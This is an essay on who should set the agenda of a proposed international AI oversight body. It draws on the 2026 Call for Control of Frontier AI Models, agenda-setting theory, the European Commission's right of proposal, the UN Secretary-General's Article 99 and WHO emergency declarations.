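# Independent Agenda-Setting Powers or State Control: Designing an International AI Body

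## What it means to set an international body's agenda

An international organization is a body that governments create, usually by treaty, for work that crosses borders, such as inspecting nuclear plants or tracking epidemics. Its agenda is the list of matters that its members will discuss and may decide, and its rules determine who can add to that list. In some organizations only governments can, while in others the organization's own officials or experts can also raise a matter that no government has asked about. Governments now face this choice for artificial intelligence (AI). More than thirty of them have endorsed exploring an international institution for the most capable AI systems, but nobody has settled who would call on it to act.

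### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). This short appeal makes three demands concerning "frontier" models, the most capable ones at any given time. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution able to set standards, enable verification and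 convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The Call does not say who would set the capability threshold in that last clause, or who would declare that a model has reached it. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, that governments treat as a reason to act. Governments could set the level years ahead, but someone will have to make the declaration quickly, and the company and its home government may well dispute it. The clause says that the institution convenes the states, which suggests that it could act by itself, but the wording would also fit an institution that meets whenever a member asks. An automatic trigger would not settle the matter, because someone must still choose the test, run it and accept the score. As the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds,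 so governments would have to negotiate all of this.

The two sponsors' remarks suggest that they have not settled it either. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer something like the IAEA, inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it carried the UN's name. In the same Politico report, which DCNews relayed in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused. The IAEA has a permanent staff with duties of its own, whereas the G7 and G20 have no permanent staff, and the government that holds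 the yearly presidency largely shapes the leaders' agenda.

The official list of 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. DCNews gave a figure of 22 states, which matches the number of names but counts Finland twice and includes the Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees, and the official page confirms this. However, the French president's own summit in November produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which credits the Call for Control with laying groundwork. By late November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 32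 states and the Commission, as Head Topics reported in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The United States and China, home to most frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable models), did not sign in September. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes their differing objections. President Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, and said after meeting Xi Jinping that a country with a big lead does not open up to its rival. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was much more receptive, asking for a "consensus-based global governance framework" at an early date. But if "consensus-based" carries its usual diplomatic meaning, a text passes only when no member state objects, so a body under that rule could take no decision that Beijing opposed. The two powers agreed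 only on a hotline for warning each other of high-risk incidents, which operates only when one of the two governments decides to use it.

Two months later UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December, made his own appeal at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which he hosted with Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados on 23 November. In his address he asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close of the summit he made a more modest request, which dpa-AFX quoted, for member states "to begin discussions".

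The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, help for countries that need it, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and shared terminology between national systems, the Emirates news agency WAM (2026) reported, and the framework would not impose a single model on everyone. Gill had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding, and the Berliner Zeitung, in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

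Both appeals rely on the word "independent", which can mean independent of companies or independent of governments. An evaluator may be independent of the company that built the model and still work in a ministry that tells it what to examine. Independence from governments is the kind that matters for who sets an agenda, but it is not explicit in either appeal.

### How an international organization works

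Most large international organizations have a similar structure. All member states meet in a plenary, often once a year. A hundred or more delegations cannot supervise day-to-day work, so a smaller governing council of elected or designated members meets more often. The secretariat, which consists of the permanent staff and their head, prepares the meetings and does the work between them. Many organizations also have an expert body of scientists or lawyers. In the IAEA, these parts are the General Conference, a 35-country Board of Governors, a secretariat under a director general, and various advisory groups.

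These parts differ in whose orders their members follow. Delegates to the plenary and the council represent their governments and act on their instructions, so a body made up of them is intergovernmental. Members of an independent body serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, is meant to be independent in this sense. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", a month before governments met in Geneva for the first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One organization usually contains both kinds of body, and much of its internal politics is friction between them.

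Governments give tasks to international staff and experts because the staff have time and specialist knowledge, and because rival governments may each trust a neutral inspector more than one sent by the other. Political scientists call this delegation. Governments nearly always keep some control over the body. They write the mandate, approve the budget, choose or confirm the head, ask for reports, and can leave. They can also grant or withhold the right to initiate work, whatever else they give. An agency might have hundreds of inspectors, excellent laboratories and a comfortable budget, and still be unable to send anyone anywhere until a government asks.

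Even routine paperwork involves the right to propose agenda items. Before a meeting, the secretariat typically drafts a provisional agenda from items that earlier decisions require, items that members have requested and, where the rules allow, items that the head of the secretariat wants to add. Delegates then adopt or amend the agenda before they discuss any substance. A matter can therefore fail before anyone has argued about its merits, either because no one with the right to submit it does so or because the delegates remove it.

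### Agenda-setting power and its parts

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which matters a body takes up, when, and in what form they reach a decision. Gill noted that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's opening weeks in 2026, against three in 2017. Such speeches show a great deal of attention to AI, but they do not put anything to a vote. Timing matters because a council that discusses a dangerous model after its release has fewer options than one that meets the week before. Form matters too, since a "general exchange of views" on AI safety will end differently from a debate on a two-page draft that includes a date and a testing requirement.

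Whoever controls the agenda can also keep a matter from being decided by not putting it forward, which scholars call gatekeeping. Gatekeeping favours the status quo, the rule or situation that stays in force when a proposal fails or is never made. There is no international rule on releasing frontier models, so if no one puts one on the agenda, developers continue to release them under whatever national law applies to them.

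"Setting the agenda" covers at least five distinct powers, and a body can hold one without the others.

| Power | What its holder can do | What stays with others |
|---|---|---|
| To propose | Put forward the text on which governments vote | Adopting the text and applying it |
| To raise an alarm | Declare formally that a danger exists, or bring it before governments | Choosing a response |
| To open an inquiry | Start gathering evidence about a particular event, company or country | Ruling on the findings and imposing penalties |
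| To choose what is studied | Pick the questions that experts will answer | Turning the answers into rules |
| To persuade | Publish arguments and recommendations under its own name | Everything else |

None of the five is a power to decide, meaning to adopt a rule or ruling that counts as the organization's own, or to enforce, meaning to make someone comply by fining them, cutting off their trade or switching off their product. Enforcement can happen without an international body. Mottley said at Bridgetown that a government buying an AI service should be able to shut it off in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of sale. Barbados could write that condition into its contracts without an international agenda, if it could find a seller willing to accept it.

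In practice, these powers overlap. If governments can only accept or reject a text, and rejecting it leaves them worse off, whoever drafted it has come close to deciding the outcome. An inquiry costs its target money and damages its reputation long before it reaches a finding. A public alarm about one company's model would probably move that company's share price the same afternoon, whatever governments did next. So when supporters of a new body promise that it would "only" set the agenda, a sceptical government has reason to ask which of the five powers they mean.

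Guterres's appeal at Bridgetown is an example of the weakest of the five. He used a summit, a press conference and the prestige of his office to tell governments what they ought to negotiate. The summit's programme included no negotiated outcome, so there was no text to accept or refuse.

### One event, two procedures

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on who can put an issue on an international body's agenda. Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in three weeks. An outside laboratory, testing the model under contract, finds that it can shut down a regional power grid with almost no human help. The company thinks the test was unrealistic. There is an international AI body with a council of governments and a technical secretariat, and its members agreed some years ago that this kind of ability crosses a threshold.

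The first kind of procedure is state-triggered, meaning that only a government can start it. The laboratory tells the company and, if national law requires it, the home government. Officials there have respectable reasons to wait, since the test may be wrong and a competitor abroad is only a few months behind. Other governments are entitled to ask for a meeting, but many would not know there was something to ask about. Gill cited a World Bank count of 500 computer-incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

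In the second week, a newspaper gets hold of the result, and a small state requests a meeting. The secretariat puts the item on the council's provisional agenda while delegates ask their governments for instructions. If the council adopts its agenda by consensus, the company's home government can block the item by objecting, and the company then releases the model on schedule. The secretariat's engineers may have believed since the first day that the model had crossed the threshold, but they had no right to raise the matter.

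Under a body-triggered procedure, the laboratory also sends its result to the secretariat. The head of the secretariat has staff repeat the test and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. This official has a right of own initiative, meaning the right to start a procedure without a request from a state, and summons the council within three days. The delegates receive the test results and a draft asking the company to postpone the release. The home government can still speak against the draft, collect votes against it, or ignore it once it passes, and the head of the secretariat has no power to delay the release. But the home government now has to make its case to the council on a date it did not pick, and the other members know what the dispute is about.

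This procedure can also fail. If the repeated test was sloppy, the company loses weeks of sales for no reason, and its government may tell the country's laboratories to stop sharing results, leaving the secretariat without that information the next time. The head of the secretariat may also fail to act on a sound result, despite having the legal right to, because the company's home government pays a large part of the budget or has a say in the head's second term. A state-triggered procedure guards better against rash officials, while a body-triggered one guards better against reluctant governments. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which danger is greater.

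Most existing bodies mix these procedures. Governments bring nearly all matters to the UN Security Council, but the Secretary-General may also bring one. A government or the Security Council can refer a situation to the International Criminal Court, and the court's prosecutor can also ask the judges for permission to open an investigation without a referral. An AI body could combine the procedures in many ways. For example, the secretariat might be able to convene the council but not draft the text, or a panel of evaluators might flag a model but need one government to second the request. The Call for Control would be compatible with any of these arrangements.

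## The power to propose: the European Commission

The right to propose the text that governments vote on is the closest of the five powers to a power to decide. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), has held this right since 1958, in a stronger form than any other international body. Political scientists still disagree about how much influence the right has given the Commission. A simple model, first developed for American school budgets, makes the disagreement easier to follow.

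### A proposer and five governments

In some American states, a school board writes the budget and residents can only approve it or vote it down. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines what happens when the budget's writer wants the largest one that will pass. When a single "agenda setter" controls the proposal, voters can compare it only with the status quo, and if the status quo is bad enough, they will accept far more spending than they wanted. The usual theory was that a majority vote produces the budget preferred by the median voter, whose preferred level of spending is in the middle. That result requires competition, so that someone is free to put the median voter's preferred budget on the ballot.

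Governments voting on an international rule can end up in the same position. Suppose five states must decide how strictly to test new AI models, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter testing. Their preferred levels are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The status quo is 1, and the only official who can make proposals wants 8. Each state votes for whichever is closer to its preferred level, the proposal or the status quo, and votes for the proposal if they are equally close.

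If the status quo, *q*, is less strict than the level a state prefers, *p*, the strictest rule the state will accept is 2*p* − *q*, which is as far above *p* as *q* is below it. The state that prefers 5 will accept a rule as strict as 9 when the status quo is 1, but only as strict as 6 when the status quo is 4.

| Strictness the state prefers | Strictest rule it accepts if the status quo is 1 | Strictest rule it accepts if the status quo is 4 |
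|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | No increase |
| 3 | 5 | No increase |
| 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | 13 | 10 |
| 9 | 17 | 14 |

If the status quo is 1, three votes out of five are enough, and nobody may change the text, the proposer gets 8 with the votes of the states that prefer 5, 7 and 9. The middle state finds 8 three steps too strict, but the existing rule is four steps too lax, so it votes for 8 and would even have let 9 pass.

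If any state can offer an amendment, the middle state moves to replace 8 with 5, and the two more lenient states support it. No further amendment can beat 5, because a stricter one would lose the votes of the states at 2, 3 and 5, and a more lenient one would lose those at 5, 7 and 9. The proposer therefore gains nothing by going first. If the vote must instead be unanimous, the most lenient state sets the limit, and the proposer gets at most 3.

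With a status quo of 4, the same proposer is much weaker. In a take-it-or-leave-it majority vote, it can get at most 6, because the middle state is already nearly content. Under unanimity, it can change nothing, because two states refuse anything stricter and three refuse anything laxer. The value of the right to propose therefore depends on how many votes a proposal needs, who may amend it, and what happens if it fails.

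Romer and Rosenthal proved that when the status quo is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces what the setter can get and may increase it. They suggested testing this in Oregon, where school boards could spend up to a legal maximum without a vote. The maximum grew by 6% a year from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916. If the model is right, a district that spent little in 1916 gave its later school board a stronger threat, and its voters should have approved larger budgets than they would have with a higher base.

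The model leaves out much of diplomacy. It has a single vote, no trading of support across issues, and a proposer who knows exactly what every state wants. Real governments negotiate with each other repeatedly and have good reason to hide how far they would compromise. In the example, the middle state would benefit from insisting that it could never accept more than 6.

Gatekeeping, by contrast, lets a sole proposer preserve an existing rule that most members want to change. Suppose the status quo is 6. The proposer still wants 8, but only two states would vote for it. Three states prefer 5 and would win if they could propose it. The proposer therefore makes no proposal, and 6 stays in force without a vote. A proposer does not have this power if others may make proposals too.

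### The Commission's rights under the treaties

Two bodies vote on most EU laws: the Council of Ministers, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, and the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly. Neither can normally propose a law. Under Article 17(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), the EU may adopt a law only on the basis of a Commission proposal, unless the treaties provide otherwise. The treaties make exceptions in a few fields, such as police cooperation, where a quarter of the governments can also propose a law. Each country has one member in the Commission, but the commissioners may not take instructions from any government.

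The Commission's advantage also depends on the rule for amendments. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (*Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*), the ministers may amend a Commission proposal only if they are unanimous. To adopt it, they usually need a qualified majority, which today means at least 15 of the 27 states (55%) with 65% of the EU's population. In the five-state example, the state that prefers 9 would veto any amendment that lowered a proposal of 8. But a qualified majority is harder to assemble than a simple majority. If the proposal needed four votes out of five, the proposer would have to win over the state that prefers 3, and could get no more than 5.

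Article 293 also allows the Commission to alter its proposal at any time until the Council has acted, which matters in the last days of a negotiation. If most ministers want a compromise that one government opposes, they cannot amend the Commission's text to include it. But if the Commission adopts the compromise as its own proposal, a qualified majority can pass it. The ministers then need the Commission's cooperation, and the Commission can ask for something in return.

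The Commission can also withdraw proposals, though much of this is housekeeping. Agence Europe's *Commission confirms intentions of focusing on major projects in 2017* reported that it withdrew 19 pending proposals as outdated in October 2016. According to EUbusiness, its 2018 programme listed another 15 for withdrawal because they were obsolete or agreement on them was impossible.

Articles 225 and 241 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) let the Parliament and the Council ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. A million citizens can also ask for one. None of these requests obliges the Commission to make a proposal, so it formally keeps control over what is proposed. Its monopoly does not cover changes to the treaties themselves, which any member government or the Parliament may propose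 under Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*.

Governments had several reasons to give the Commission a monopoly on proposals. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, gives one from voting theory. If everyone can make proposals and a majority decides, the losers of each vote will keep coming back with new texts, and the voting may never end. A single proposer prevents that. Kleine (2013), in *Informal Governance in the European Union*, gives commitment as another reason. Governments that had agreed on economic integration knew they would come under pressure at home to go slow, so they left the choice and timing of proposals to officials who would not face that pressure. Small states also regarded the monopoly as insurance against domination by large ones, and they helped to defeat some governments' attempts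 to weaken it in the negotiations that led to the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997.

Pollack also distinguishes formal from informal agenda setting, though people often use the same name for both. Formal agenda setting is the ability to put a proposal to voters that they can adopt more easily than amend. Informal agenda setting is the ability to define a problem and offer a solution that governments will converge on, and it requires no legal right. It works best when governments are unsure what they want and international officials know more than they do.

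By this definition, the Commission's formal power varies with the subject. Pollack rates it as minimal or nonexistent where the Council must be unanimous both to amend and to adopt a proposal, since one government can then block it. He calls it considerable where a qualified majority can adopt a proposal but only unanimity can amend it. Governments have deliberately used these rules to limit the Commission's power. When they brought asylum and immigration into the ordinary EU system in the Treaty of Amsterdam, they made the Commission share the right to propose with the member states for five years and kept unanimity in the Council. Pollack describes the Commission as being "on trial" in that period. The Commission was then to gain the sole right to propose, but majority voting would need a further unanimous decision.

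Later treaties reduced this power. When the Parliament and the Council cannot agree on a law, a conciliation committee of the two works out a joint text, and Article 293 lifts the unanimity requirement at that stage. The Commission can neither block the result nor withdraw the proposal. Kleine cites the political scientist Christophe Crombez, who concluded in 2000 that this had made Commission proposals irrelevant. She calls that the gloomiest reading, and it does seem to go too far. The Commission still decides whether to propose a law, and much of its first draft usually survives the negotiations.

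### The empty chair, 1965–66

In 1965, the Commission's first president, Walter Hallstein, tried to use the right of proposal against France, the strongest government in what was then a community of six. France badly wanted a settlement on financing the common agricultural policy, which supported farmers' incomes. Hallstein tied that settlement to a system of central financing that would have strengthened the community's institutions. In the model's terms, he was relying on a status quo that was bad for France, which would have to accept more integration than it liked or risk going without the farm money.

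Hallstein had misjudged both the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and the other governments. Moravcsik (1999), in *A New Statecraft?*, reports that he ignored warnings from French and German colleagues in the Commission. Kleine recounts that he also made the proposal public before consulting the Council, which annoyed other delegations as well as the French. He had done something similar in 1960, when he leaked a proposal on the customs union to the press and every government in the Council rebuked the Commission.

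De Gaulle, who also opposed the coming extension of majority voting to agriculture, withdrew France's senior representatives. This "empty chair" policy blocked lawmaking for half a year. The model does not include this option, because its voters can only vote yes or no. A government can also stay away, and a body that needs its presence then cannot vote.

The crisis ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise, an unofficial understanding among the governments that gave each state an extra-legal veto when its "vital interests" were at stake. The governments also agreed that the Commission should contact them before adopting an important proposal, and should not publish a proposal until they had received the text. The treaty did not change, and the Commission kept its monopoly on proposals. But when any state can veto a proposal, it needs unanimous support rather than a majority, which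 in the five-state example reduces the proposer's best result from 8 to 3.

### The single market programme, 1985

Twenty years later, Jacques Delors had far more success as Commission president with a different method. Before taking office in January 1985, he toured the capitals. He would have preferred to work on monetary union, but he found that the only project with wide support was removing barriers to trade within the community. He and Arthur Cockfield, the commissioner for the internal market, presented about 300 measures in a single White Paper, with 1992 as the deadline.

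Almost nothing in the White Paper was new. Governments had been discussing many of the measures for a decade or more, and one official told Moravcsik that Cockfield had found most of them in colleagues' desk drawers. The Commission's contribution was to combine them into one plan. No national official had both the knowledge and the incentive to do this, because customs forms, food regulations, industrial standards and financial services belonged to different ministries in every country, and those ministries often protected the industries they regulated. The Commission was better placed because it was small, had a general brief and stood at some distance from national lobbies.

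The governments accepted the programme and made it workable by changing the treaty through the Single European Act of 1986, which introduced qualified majority voting for most of the programme's measures. Until then, each measure could go only as far as the least willing government would accept. Afterwards, the Commission only had to find a text that a qualified majority preferred to the existing barriers, which served exporting countries poorly.

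Pollack treats the programme as the nearest thing to an ideal case of informal agenda setting, because the Commission had a clear strategy and the governments did not yet know what they wanted. He also credits the Commission with mobilizing multinational companies. But according to Moravcsik, the main group of large European firms at first discouraged the Commission from pursuing the plan, and became an influential supporter only after governments had agreed to it.

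### How often governments needed the Commission

The single market made Delors famous, and many scholars concluded that integration depended on leaders like him. Andrew Moravcsik thought they had generalized from an exception. He examined five major bargains: the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s, the agricultural policy in the 1960s, the monetary system in the 1970s, the Single European Act, and the Maastricht Treaty in the early 1990s. Earlier studies had usually shown only that international officials were active and that the talks succeeded. Moravcsik asked whether the officials had launched the ideas, brokered the compromises or rallied support at home in each case. Most importantly, he asked whether some government had done the same thing or could easily have done it.

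Moravcsik found a distinctive contribution in one of five cases, the Single European Act, and even there he judged it secondary. It made the agreement broader and quicker to reach but did not change who gained most. In the other four cases, the Commission and well-known European leaders had less influence than legend suggests. Jean Monnet, often called the father of European integration, wanted an atomic energy community in the 1950s and privately urged leaders to drop the common market. The Commission wanted a farm policy with low prices and open trade, but governments created one with high prices and protection. Roy Jenkins, the Commission's president in the late 1970s, estimated his own share of the proposals for the monetary system at less than a quarter, which Moravcsik thought generous. At Maastricht, Delors lost to Germany on nearly every disputed point about monetary union.

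Moravcsik attributes this to governments having far more staff and experts than the Commission. They usually know what they want, and if a compromise is available, one of them will find it. International officials can influence the outcome only when governments fail to combine what their own ministries and industries know, as in 1985. Pollack reached a similar conclusion about the Amsterdam negotiations, for which governments had years to prepare. He found little sign that the Commission had changed the result.

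The EU's committee system is at least one smaller counterexample. Governments use hundreds of committees to supervise how the Commission uses the powers they have given it. Blom-Hansen (2008) traces the idea to the Commission itself, which suggested such committees in the negotiations of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when it had no formal power over the matter.

Moravcsik's evidence is strong on the question he asked, but he chose treaty negotiations because the Commission has no special rights in them. They show what officials can achieve by persuasion but not how much the monopoly on proposals matters in ordinary lawmaking, and he says his analysis would need changes to cover that. He is also careful about applying his findings to other organizations. If even the well-staffed Commission seldom mattered in these talks, a weaker secretariat might matter even less. But the governments he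 studied were about a dozen rich democracies with excellent civil services and decades of practice at negotiating with one another. Among nearly 200 states, many would know less and useful outside proposals might be scarcer, so a secretariat might matter more. AI probably fits this second case better, at least for governments with few specialists of their own.

### Whose priorities become law

In *Power or Luck?*, Buket Oztas and Amie Kreppel (2022) tested the Commission's influence on ordinary legislation. They compared the initiatives that the Commission listed as most important in its annual work programmes with the priorities that the other institutions had announced, including those in the conclusions of the European Council (the regular summit of heads of state and government). They then checked which initiatives became law.

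*European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence*, the two researchers' summary of their own work in JCMS, reports that nearly 60% of the initiatives the Commission listed from 2000 to 2014 became law. Most national governments in the EU do better with their own programmes. The chance of success fell by more than 30% when no other institution had a matching priority, and it fell further when the initiative would have taken the EU into a new field. Still, almost 40% of the successful initiatives had no explicit match. If the 60% and 40% figures are right, a little under a quarter of everything the Commission listed became law although no other institution had publicly asked for it.

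Kreppel's *The Limitations of the Inside Track* starts instead from the laws adopted over a decade, and finds that just 40% came directly from the Commission's stated priorities. The Commission drafted nearly all the others too, because the treaties require it, but they were things it had not put on its own list, such as routine updates and requests from others. An earlier article by Kreppel and the same co-author, *Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune?*, covers 2000 to 2011 and distinguishes a technical agenda setter, which prepares the text, from a political one, which gets the policy it wants. It places the Commission nearer the technical role.

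These numbers may understate the Commission's influence, because a shared priority does not show who had the idea. Heads of government may have listed a topic because the Commission had spent a year persuading them to, a possibility Oztas and Kreppel acknowledge. The numbers could also overstate its influence, because a sensible Commission leaves hopeless ideas off its list, and those failures never enter the data.

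The European Commission also shortened its list of planned initiatives. A slide for its *Commission Work Programme 2017* shows the number of key initiatives falling from 130 a year in 2009–2014 to 23 in 2015 and 21 in 2017. A shorter list should be easier to deliver, regardless of any change in the Commission's power.

### Consultation before the proposal

The model assumes that the official who writes a proposal knows how each voter will react. The Commission has to find this out, mostly by asking the governments. Mareike Kleine studied this process for the period 1958 to 2009, comparing the treaty rules with evidence from archives and interviews. The Commission should have been powerful because it could choose among possible proposals, rely on its own expertise and wait for the right moment. In Kleine's account, the governments weakened all three advantages without changing the treaty.

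The Commission first lost control over the choice of subjects. From 1974 the heads of government met regularly as the European Council, which had no place in the treaty at the time. Their conclusions did not bind the Commission, but it could hardly ignore instructions from the people who had signed the treaty. Kleine cites a confidential study in which the Commission traced the origin of its own proposals for 1991 and 1992. Only 6% were its own initiatives, and those were rather harmless, such as a plan to rearrange radio frequencies for transport systems. This was under Delors, in what many regard as the Commission's best years. The 6% is much lower than Kreppel's 40% partly because the Commission traced where each idea had begun, while Kreppel looked at whether the Commission had made it a priority.

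Delors did not see the summits as a defeat. He attended them, introduced most of the community business, and used the leaders' backing to overrule opponents inside the Commission. In *Setting the EU's agenda in time of crises*, Bocquillon and Kassim reject the common view that the European Council has displaced the Commission. They say it misunderstands how the two institutions deal with each other. If the Commission's president brings an idea to a summit and the leaders send it back as an instruction, most statistics will count it as the leaders' idea.

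The Commission's second weakness was its limited expertise of its own. In 1969 it had about 5,000 staff, including translators, and consulted more than 10,000 government experts on its proposals. By 1993 it had some 12,000 permanent officials, not counting translators, fewer than the city of Edinburgh employed. Later researchers counted over 1,200 expert groups, and by one estimate at least two-thirds of the experts came from governments. Kleine warns that the records are poor and the totals rough.

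The expert who advised the Commission on a draft often negotiated the same draft later in the Council. Émile Noël, the Commission's most senior official, complained in 1973 that his staff would work out a compromise with national experts, who then returned with instructions and reopened it. Under the model, a government should behave this way, learning the proposal early, understating what it would accept, and bargaining twice. Agriculture was the exception. The Commission built up an agriculture department so large that colleagues called it an empire. The department had its own lawyers and specialists, and Kleine finds that it followed the formal rules much more closely when preparing proposals.

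Third, the Commission lost control over when its proposals would be decided on, though it still chose when to submit them. Governments began routinely sending each proposal to working groups of national officials before ministers would discuss it, and a proposal could stay there for years.

Kleine argues that a law which looks harmless in Brussels can suddenly ruin an industry in one country, and that a government under such pressure may defy the law altogether. She does not regard softening or delaying such proposals as sabotage, because this is how governments kept one another in the system. This is a fair defence of consultation, and the empty chair crisis supports it. Consultation also leaves the Commission with less freedom than its formal monopoly suggests. A proposal that has passed through 27 sets of national experts has already lost much of what a government might object to, so its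 easy passage afterwards is weak evidence of the Commission's strength.

### What a global body would lack

Whatever influence the Commission has depends on institutions around it that no proposed AI body has. One is a court that can bind governments and that enforces the lawmaking procedure as well as the laws. In 1980 the European Court of Justice annulled a production quota for a corn sweetener because the Council had adopted it without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. Ministers have reason to follow the rule that only a unanimous Council may amend a proposal, because they know a court could strike down a law passed in breach of it. The Commission can also take a government to court for failing to apply a law. In a global body without a court, an outvoted government could ignore the result, so governments would have less reason to fight over the proposal.

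Majority voting would be hard to obtain as well. Kleine found that even in the EU, ministers usually avoid a vote and try to accommodate a colleague in serious trouble at home, but the possibility of a vote gives that colleague a reason to bargain. Most global bodies run by member states decide by consensus, and China has asked for a "consensus-based" framework for AI. Under consensus, the limit on any proposal is 2*p* − *q* for the least willing state. If a government is content to have no international rule on frontier models, its *p* equals *q*. Its limit is then the status quo, so no proposal for such a rule can pass while it objects.

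The Commission answers to the European Parliament as well as to governments. Citizens have elected the Parliament's members directly since 1979. The members approve the Commission's president and can dismiss the whole Commission. In 1999 the Commission of Jacques Santer resigned after independent experts appointed by the Parliament reported fraud and favouritism. Members also vote on laws, so people who dislike a proposal can fight it in the Parliament as well as through their own ministry. Nobody has suggested a workable way to elect such a chamber for the whole world. Without one, the head of a global AI secretariat with the sole right to make proposals would answer only to governments, including those whose companies the proposals were meant to restrain.

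## The power to raise an alarm: the UN Secretary-General and the World Health Organization

An official with the power to raise an alarm can force governments to attend to a matter at a time they did not choose, though governments still make every decision about it. Unlike the European Commission, which influences governments through the text it puts in front of them, such an official doesn't need a text. Two officials hold this power under written rules. The UN Secretary-General can bring a danger before the Security Council, and the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an international health emergency.

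### Article 99 of the UN Charter

Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter which "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. The Council has 15 members, five of which are permanent and hold a veto. When the Secretary-General invokes the article, the Council's rules oblige its president to call a meeting, without needing any member's agreement.

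Secretaries-General have seldom invoked Article 99, though counts differ. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) treats António Guterres's letter of December 2023 as the fourth explicit use and the first since 1989, while Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, counts six earlier ones. The total exceeds a hundred if it includes letters that echo the article without citing it.

Dag Hammarskjöld sent one of those indirect letters on 13 July 1960, asking for an urgent meeting on the Congo, where the army had mutinied and Belgium had sent in troops. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) describes this as most likely the first time that an implicit use of the article led to immediate Council action. Within a day the Council had authorized military assistance. But the Congolese government had asked for that help itself, and no permanent member vetoed it.

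Kurt Waldheim, Secretary-General from 1972 to 1981, warned the Council about Lebanon a few months before he hoped to win another term, but the Council did not decide to meet at that time. Because any permanent member can veto a reappointment, a Secretary-General who wants another term has a good reason to keep quiet about matters those members would rather avoid.

Guterres invoked the article on 6 December 2023, after more than eight weeks of war in Gaza. He was in his second term, by convention the last. The Council met two days later, and he told it, "We are at a breaking point" (UN Security Council, 2023). The United Arab Emirates had proposed a draft resolution calling for an immediate humanitarian ceasefire, and at least 97 states co-sponsored it within 24 hours (UN, 2023). Thirteen members voted for it, Britain abstained, and the United States vetoed it.

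Just Security, a law and policy forum, had correctly predicted that the letter would produce a meeting but leave the Council's politics unchanged. Even the meeting was a modest gain, because the United Arab Emirates was already pressing for a ceasefire resolution and any Council member can ask for a meeting. Guterres had more influence over the timing, since his letter brought forward the vote and therefore the veto. Article 99 would be more useful for a danger that no government on the Council wanted to mention.

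### From a report to a declared emergency

WHO's procedure is much more elaborate. It is based on the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries and took their present form in 2005. *Monkeypox as a PHEIC* (Wenham and Eccleston-Turner, 2022) lists the three conditions for what WHO formally calls a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

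Under the current text, attached to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a government must use a standard questionnaire to assess unusual health events on its territory. Within 24 hours of the assessment, it must report any event that might qualify as an international emergency. Because governments are not always prompt or candid, Article 9 also lets WHO use reports from other sources, which in practice include doctors, newspapers and online disease-tracking networks. Other governments must tell WHO, as far as practicable, when they find infected travellers or contaminated goods arriving from abroad.

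Before acting on an outside report, WHO has to put it to the government concerned and try to verify it. The government has 24 hours to reply and to supply the information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the government declines the offer and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Before the 2024 amendments, the wording was "may" rather than "should".

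Next, the Director-General consults the affected government. If they do not agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the question goes to an emergency committee of outside experts, whom the Director-General picks from a standing roster. At least one should be a nominee of the affected state. That state can present its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement. After the committee gives its views, the Director-General makes the final determination and must publish those views and the committee's membership.

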